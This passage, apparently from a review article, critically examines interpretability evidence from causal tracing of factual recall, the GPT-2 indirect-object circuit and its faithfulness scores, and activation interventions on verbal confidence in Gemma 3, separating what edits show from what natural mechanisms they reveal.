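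The restored activation is natural, but it is placed in an unnatural run. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. If this holds for each coordinate, a noised embedding is about √(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.2 times as far from the average embedding as a real token's is. Using less noise doesn't easily solve the problem, because the model can recover the right answer when the noise is only slightly weaker, as Heimersheim and Nanda note. Meng and colleagues found their results robust to other noise settings, but those tests don't show what happens when the corrupted prompt contains a real subject.

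### Replacing the subject instead of adding noise

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared corrupting prompts with noise and with real replacements, using 145 pairs of factual prompts. For example, they replaced the landmark in "The Eiffel Tower is in" with the Colosseum. They then restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time in GPT-2 XL. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but that peak was no longer prominent with a real replacement. Across several choices of how many layers to restore together, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a real replacement.

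Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's ordinary processing, and their best evidence comes from the indirect object identification (IOI) task. On clean prompts, the name mover heads give 58% of their attention to the right name. When they replaced the repeated name with the other one, the heads switched their attention accordingly. When they added noise to the repeated name instead, the heads gave 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the heads that guide the name movers brought back the whole logit difference after a replacement, but only 49% of it after noise.

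This doesn't prove that the original peak was an artefact. Noise also removes what the two landmarks have in common, so layers that process this shared information could matter only in the noise experiment. Zhang and Nanda don't call the noise results illusory. Token replacement produced the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J.

The number of layers restored together also affects how localized the result looks. With noise, restoring one MLP layer at a time gave only a weak peak at layer 15. Restoring 3, 5 or 10 layers together gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of their separate effects. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend interpreting such a result as a joint effect of the layers restored together.

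The emphasis on the subject's last token depends on the output measure. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the subject's middle tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio, measured by probability | Ratio, measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Real replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token stands out more when the corrupted prompt contains a real subject, which supports this part of the original claim. But its advantage is small when measured by logit difference, and it disappears when the prompt is corrupted with noise instead.

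### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues also showed that their editing method, ROME, could change a fact by rewriting one middle MLP layer, which seemed to confirm that the model stored the fact there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly. If tracing finds where the model stores a fact, edits should work best at layers with large tracing effects.

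"Does Localization Inform Editing?" found that a larger causal tracing effect at a layer did not predict greater edit success there. At layer 6, where researchers usually apply ROME to GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

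Those percentages make the test look stronger than it was. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably came from edits to that layer, and tracing had little left to predict. Better evidence comes from tests with five editing goals, such as erasing or reinforcing a fact, and four editing methods. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

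Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that only some do, but they don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong. If they are right, an edit could override information from elsewhere. ROME's success then supports the control claim that people can change facts by editing these layers. It adds little support for the natural-mechanism claim, especially since Makelov and colleagues found that some ROME edits closely resemble patches along partly dormant directions.

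### Factual recall in newer models

Later studies have narrowed the original claim. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) separates facts a model has memorised from answers it guesses or reaches through shallow cues, and reports different tracing results for each. An average over prompts the model answers correctly may therefore combine several mechanisms.

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, applied causal tracing to 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models showed the familiar peak in early MLP layers, but Qwen models, and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, showed larger effects in early attention layers. But when the researchers held those attention layers at their corrupted values, the restoration effect hardly fell. They concluded that this test had failed to suppress attention, and switched to setting five consecutive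 layers to zero, which did support a role for attention. The attention peak may instead have come from the noise added to the inputs. Zeroing five layers is too drastic an intervention to show which explanation is right.

Causal tracing is also sensitive to wording. In an example from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), it located the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris at layer 16 for "is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for a third phrasing. The peak for one prompt therefore isn't necessarily the location of the fact, though three prompts are too few to tell how common such shifts are.

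*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds the same early site, with a weaker peak, in models that fill in masked words instead of generating text from left to right. However, the study again uses noise with three times the standard deviation of the embeddings.

*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) studied mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many small MLPs, called experts. In Qwen3-30B, restoring a whole block of experts at layer 44 raised the logit difference by 0.90 on held-out facts. One expert's contribution accounted for 51% of this increase. A contribution taken from an unrelated fact had almost no effect (−0.03), so the recovery did not come from inserting just any clean activity. In Mixtral, the selected expert did worse than other active experts,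 but the pair of experts that the model normally used did better than other pairs.

These results concern the prompt's last token, so they don't directly test Meng and colleagues' site, the subject's last token. Lu and colleagues also say their effects don't identify where a model stores knowledge, but their work shows that researchers can restore a block successfully without learning which part of it matters.

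As of the end of 2026, there is good evidence that activations at the subject's last token carry information about the subject, and that middle MLP layers contribute to that information in GPT-style models. The evidence that models store particular facts in particular layers is weak. A stronger test would use real replacement subjects and several phrasings, and measure how far the hybrid states are from natural ones.

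### The circuit for indirect objects

The 26-head circuit for the IOI task is among the most studied results in language-model interpretability. Some of its early heads detect the repeated name, the S-inhibition heads turn the name movers' attention away from it, and the name movers copy the other name to the output.

To test whether the circuit was enough, Wang and colleagues ran the model on a normal prompt and replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with their averages over sentences with three unrelated names. They did the same for heads in the circuit at token positions where they had no hypothesized role. The remaining circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

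This is the circuit's faithfulness score:

average logit difference with only the circuit intact ÷ average logit difference of the full model.

In the intervened state, the circuit's heads respond to one prompt, while many other heads are fixed at their average outputs over different prompts. A head may never produce its average output, and the model almost certainly never produces the full combination without intervention. The 87% score correctly measures performance in that state, but the score might differ under another reasonable ablation.

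### How the faithfulness score changes

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that it often isn't. They changed one part of the procedure at a time:

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between components instead of whole heads | Much higher; the median is well over 100% when token positions are specified |
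| Use values from another prompt instead of averages | Lower; the difference is significant for heads but not for connections |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Put the repeated name first in the opening clause | Higher than when it comes second |
| Average over more three-name prompts | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt before averaging | Much higher |

The result for connections is the hardest to reconcile with the original claim, because Wang and colleagues specified which connections and positions matter. A score above 100% means the proposed circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, so the ablation must have removed something that normally works against the right answer.

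The order of averaging also matters because small denominators can inflate the percentages for individual prompts. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 4/4.1, or 98%. Calculating each prompt's percentage first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. Miller and colleagues found individual scores in the tens of thousands of percent, probably because some denominators were close to zero. But even the scores for the middle half of prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, which a few tiny denominators can't explain. The circuit matches the model better on average than on many individual prompts.

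Some of this variation arises because the correct circuit depends on the ablation, rather than from error. Miller and colleagues show this with a small Tracr network that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only each character's position. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection belongs in the circuit. Replacing the connection's value with one from another prompt preserves the positions, so the network still works and the connection appears unnecessary. When Miller and colleagues matched the "correct" circuit to the ablation, three automatic search methods recovered it perfectly.

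The choice of ablation therefore helps define what is being estimated. A researcher who wants to include the mechanism that makes GPT-2 produce a name at all needs a different test from one who asks only how it chooses between two names. But this doesn't justify every choice, since calculating averages from more prompts leaves the question unchanged. If the score depends on the number of prompts, that is partly a measurement problem.

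### Later tests of the circuit

The main heads have held up better than the score. When Zhang and Nanda patched single heads after changing the repeated name, they found only one of the three name movers, but every head they detected was in the published circuit. When they changed the names in the opening clause instead, they found all three with almost all of their methods. These results agree with the published circuit across several corruptions and output measures, but they all come from patching.

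*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applied statistical tests to six circuits, including this one. The two synthetic circuits behaved as an ideal circuit should. The circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) repeats one of Miller and colleagues' findings with different circuits. Its automatic search kept 5% of GPT-2's connections. Whichever name order the search used, the resulting circuit scored higher on sentences in which the repeated name came first. The difference in scores may therefore have more to do with the prompts than with Wang and colleagues' choice of heads.

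Average scores are also a poor guide to mistakes. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), GPT-2 Small produced the right name on 79.7% of prompts. When Zhang and colleagues compared only the scores of the two names, the model preferred the wrong one on 640 of 60,000 prompts. Errors this rare barely affect an average, which helps explain how a circuit that reproduces only 10% of them can still score well.

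The claim that these heads help GPT-2 Small choose the right name still holds, and the roles of the name movers and S-inhibition heads are well supported. The evidence does not support the claim that the 26 heads fully account for the task. The description of some heads as backups is also less certain, since Ahmad and colleagues found that much of the apparent compensation on this task reflects a constant opposing effect rather than one that switches on when other heads are removed.

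### Verbal confidence in Gemma 3

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues measured how far their interventions moved the activations, which the earlier studies had not done. They showed Gemma 3 27B a trivia question with the model's own earlier answer, then asked it to choose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

Kumaran and colleagues argue that the model usually computes its confidence early, stores the result at the newline after the answer, and retrieves it later, rather than computing it only at the final colon, just before it replies. A transformer's attention cannot use later tokens, so the activations at that newline cannot depend on the request for a confidence rating, which comes afterwards.

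They tested this in several ways:

- **Steering.** They built a difference-of-means vector from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions. Adding it at the newline raised the stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered it, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the effect peaked later, at layers 30 to 35.
- **Patching.** They replaced the answer's embeddings with averages, which reduced the stated confidence to the lowest level. Restoring the newline's original activation at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the loss.
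- **Noising.** Despite the name, this was mean ablation. At the newline, it partly disrupted the confidence rating.
- **Swapping.** They inserted the newline's activation from another question. Stated confidence moved towards that question's level.
- **Blocking attention.** With a shorter prompt, preventing the final colon from attending to the newline changed about 21% of ratings, compared with about 10% when they blocked its attention to the next token.

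The token after the newline was the control. Restoring it recovered −1.4%, or essentially nothing, and the other interventions there also had little effect.

### What the control position rules out

Kumaran and colleagues compared each activation before and after the intervention at layer 25. They then compared these changes with the differences between activations on different questions.

| Intervention | Cosine similarity at the newline | Cosine similarity at the control token | Similarity that 95% of natural pairs exceed (newline, control) |
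|---|---|---|---|
| Steering at strength 2 | 0.999 | 0.998–0.999 | 0.998, 0.997 |
| Steering at strength 5 | 0.992–0.994 | 0.993–0.995 | 0.998, 0.997 |
| Patching | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998, 0.998 |
| Mean ablation | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998, 0.997 |

The lengths of the activations also stayed within the natural range. Kumaran and colleagues describe all of these changes as well within natural variation, but stronger steering fails their own comparison. A cosine of 0.992 means an angle of about 7°, roughly twice the angle for 0.998. Steering at strength 2 passes, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the stronger steering.

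The control token did not show a similar effect, which rules out one simple explanation, that any disturbance of this size near the end of the answer changes the confidence rating.

It doesn't rule out a hidden pathway at the newline. Later layers may hardly use the control token, in which case no disturbance there, natural or not, would matter. The steering vectors at the two positions may also point in different directions, and only one might activate a normally silent unit. Liu and Chen tested unmodified models and found almost no relationship between distance at the site and reliance on unusual activity in later layers.

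Cosine similarity is also a weak measure here, because all the activations at the newline are so alike. Suppose each is the sum of a shared vector of length 100 and an individual part of length 4, with the individual parts perpendicular to each other and to the shared vector. Two natural activations then have a cosine similarity of 0.998. Adding a vector of length 5.7 to one of them, along a direction in which natural activations never vary, also gives a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original. Cosine similarity therefore doesn't distinguish switching to another question's activation from moving along a dormant direction. Subtracting the shared average first, or measuring the distance from the nearest natural activations, would be more informative.

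For patching, the measured change also misses the most unnatural part of the run, the answer's embeddings. The inserted activation comes from an ordinary prompt, but those embeddings are averages that may not match any token's. In mean ablation, the inserted activation is itself an average, which can look more typical than any real activation. Kumaran and colleagues warn that averaging high-confidence and low-confidence states doesn't produce a state of medium confidence.

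The swaps provide better evidence than the drift measurements. Kumaran and colleagues replaced activations in the same high-confidence questions with activations from either low-confidence questions or other high-confidence questions, matched for length. Both kinds of swap insert a real activation at the same position, but activations from low-confidence questions lowered the rating more. Putting high-confidence activations into low-confidence questions raised it. A general disturbance would not produce this pattern, and a hidden pathway could do so only if it also tracked the confidence of the question the activation came from.

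The main result also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B, on two other sets of questions, and in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model. The exception was that mean ablation at Magistral's newline had no more effect than at the control token. Kumaran and colleagues found confidence information throughout Magistral's written reasoning, so the model may have other ways to retrieve it. They measured drift only in Gemma and describe stored confidence as the dominant mechanism, not the only one.

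The natural-mechanism claim is therefore better supported than the other two, even though the drift test is weak. No one has yet directly tested whether the effect depends on unusual activity in later neurons. A sensible next check would be to clamp those neurons to their natural ranges during the swaps.

### Effects and mechanisms compared

In both subspace searches and steering, showing that an edit works is different from showing what mechanism the model uses. For steering, *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) took 24 randomly chosen attention heads, one at a time, and searched for the best possible edit at each to make a model more truthful. At five of these heads, editing that head alone worked about as well as editing a larger set of 16 heads, although none of the five was a good place to read off whether a statement was true. The success of these edits therefore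 couldn't show where the model represents truthfulness.

| Finding | What survives as a claim about the edit | Claim about the natural mechanism | What the mechanism claim still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | Restoring middle-layer activations at the subject's last token recovers part of the answer after noise | Middle MLP layers recall facts about the subject: partly supported in GPT-style models, weak for particular layers | Real replacement subjects, several phrasings and a check of overlap |
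| Indirect-object circuit | The 26 heads keep 87% of the logit difference under the original ablation | These heads carry out the task: well supported for the main heads, not for the circuit as a complete account | Agreement on individual prompts, including errors, under several ablations |
| Verbal confidence | Changing the newline's activation changes the stated confidence | Gemma stores its confidence there and retrieves it later: fairly well supported, mainly by the swaps | A test for hidden pathways in later layers and a better measure of distance |
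| Subspace alignment | Swapping activations along a learned direction gives the predicted answer | The network uses that direction for the variable: depends on the site and the search | The whole-state effect for comparison and a clamping test, especially inside MLP layers |
| Steering | Adding the vector changes behaviour at the strengths tested | The network represents the concept at that site: weak if successful steering is the only evidence | Control vectors, a dose-response curve and effects at strengths close to natural states |
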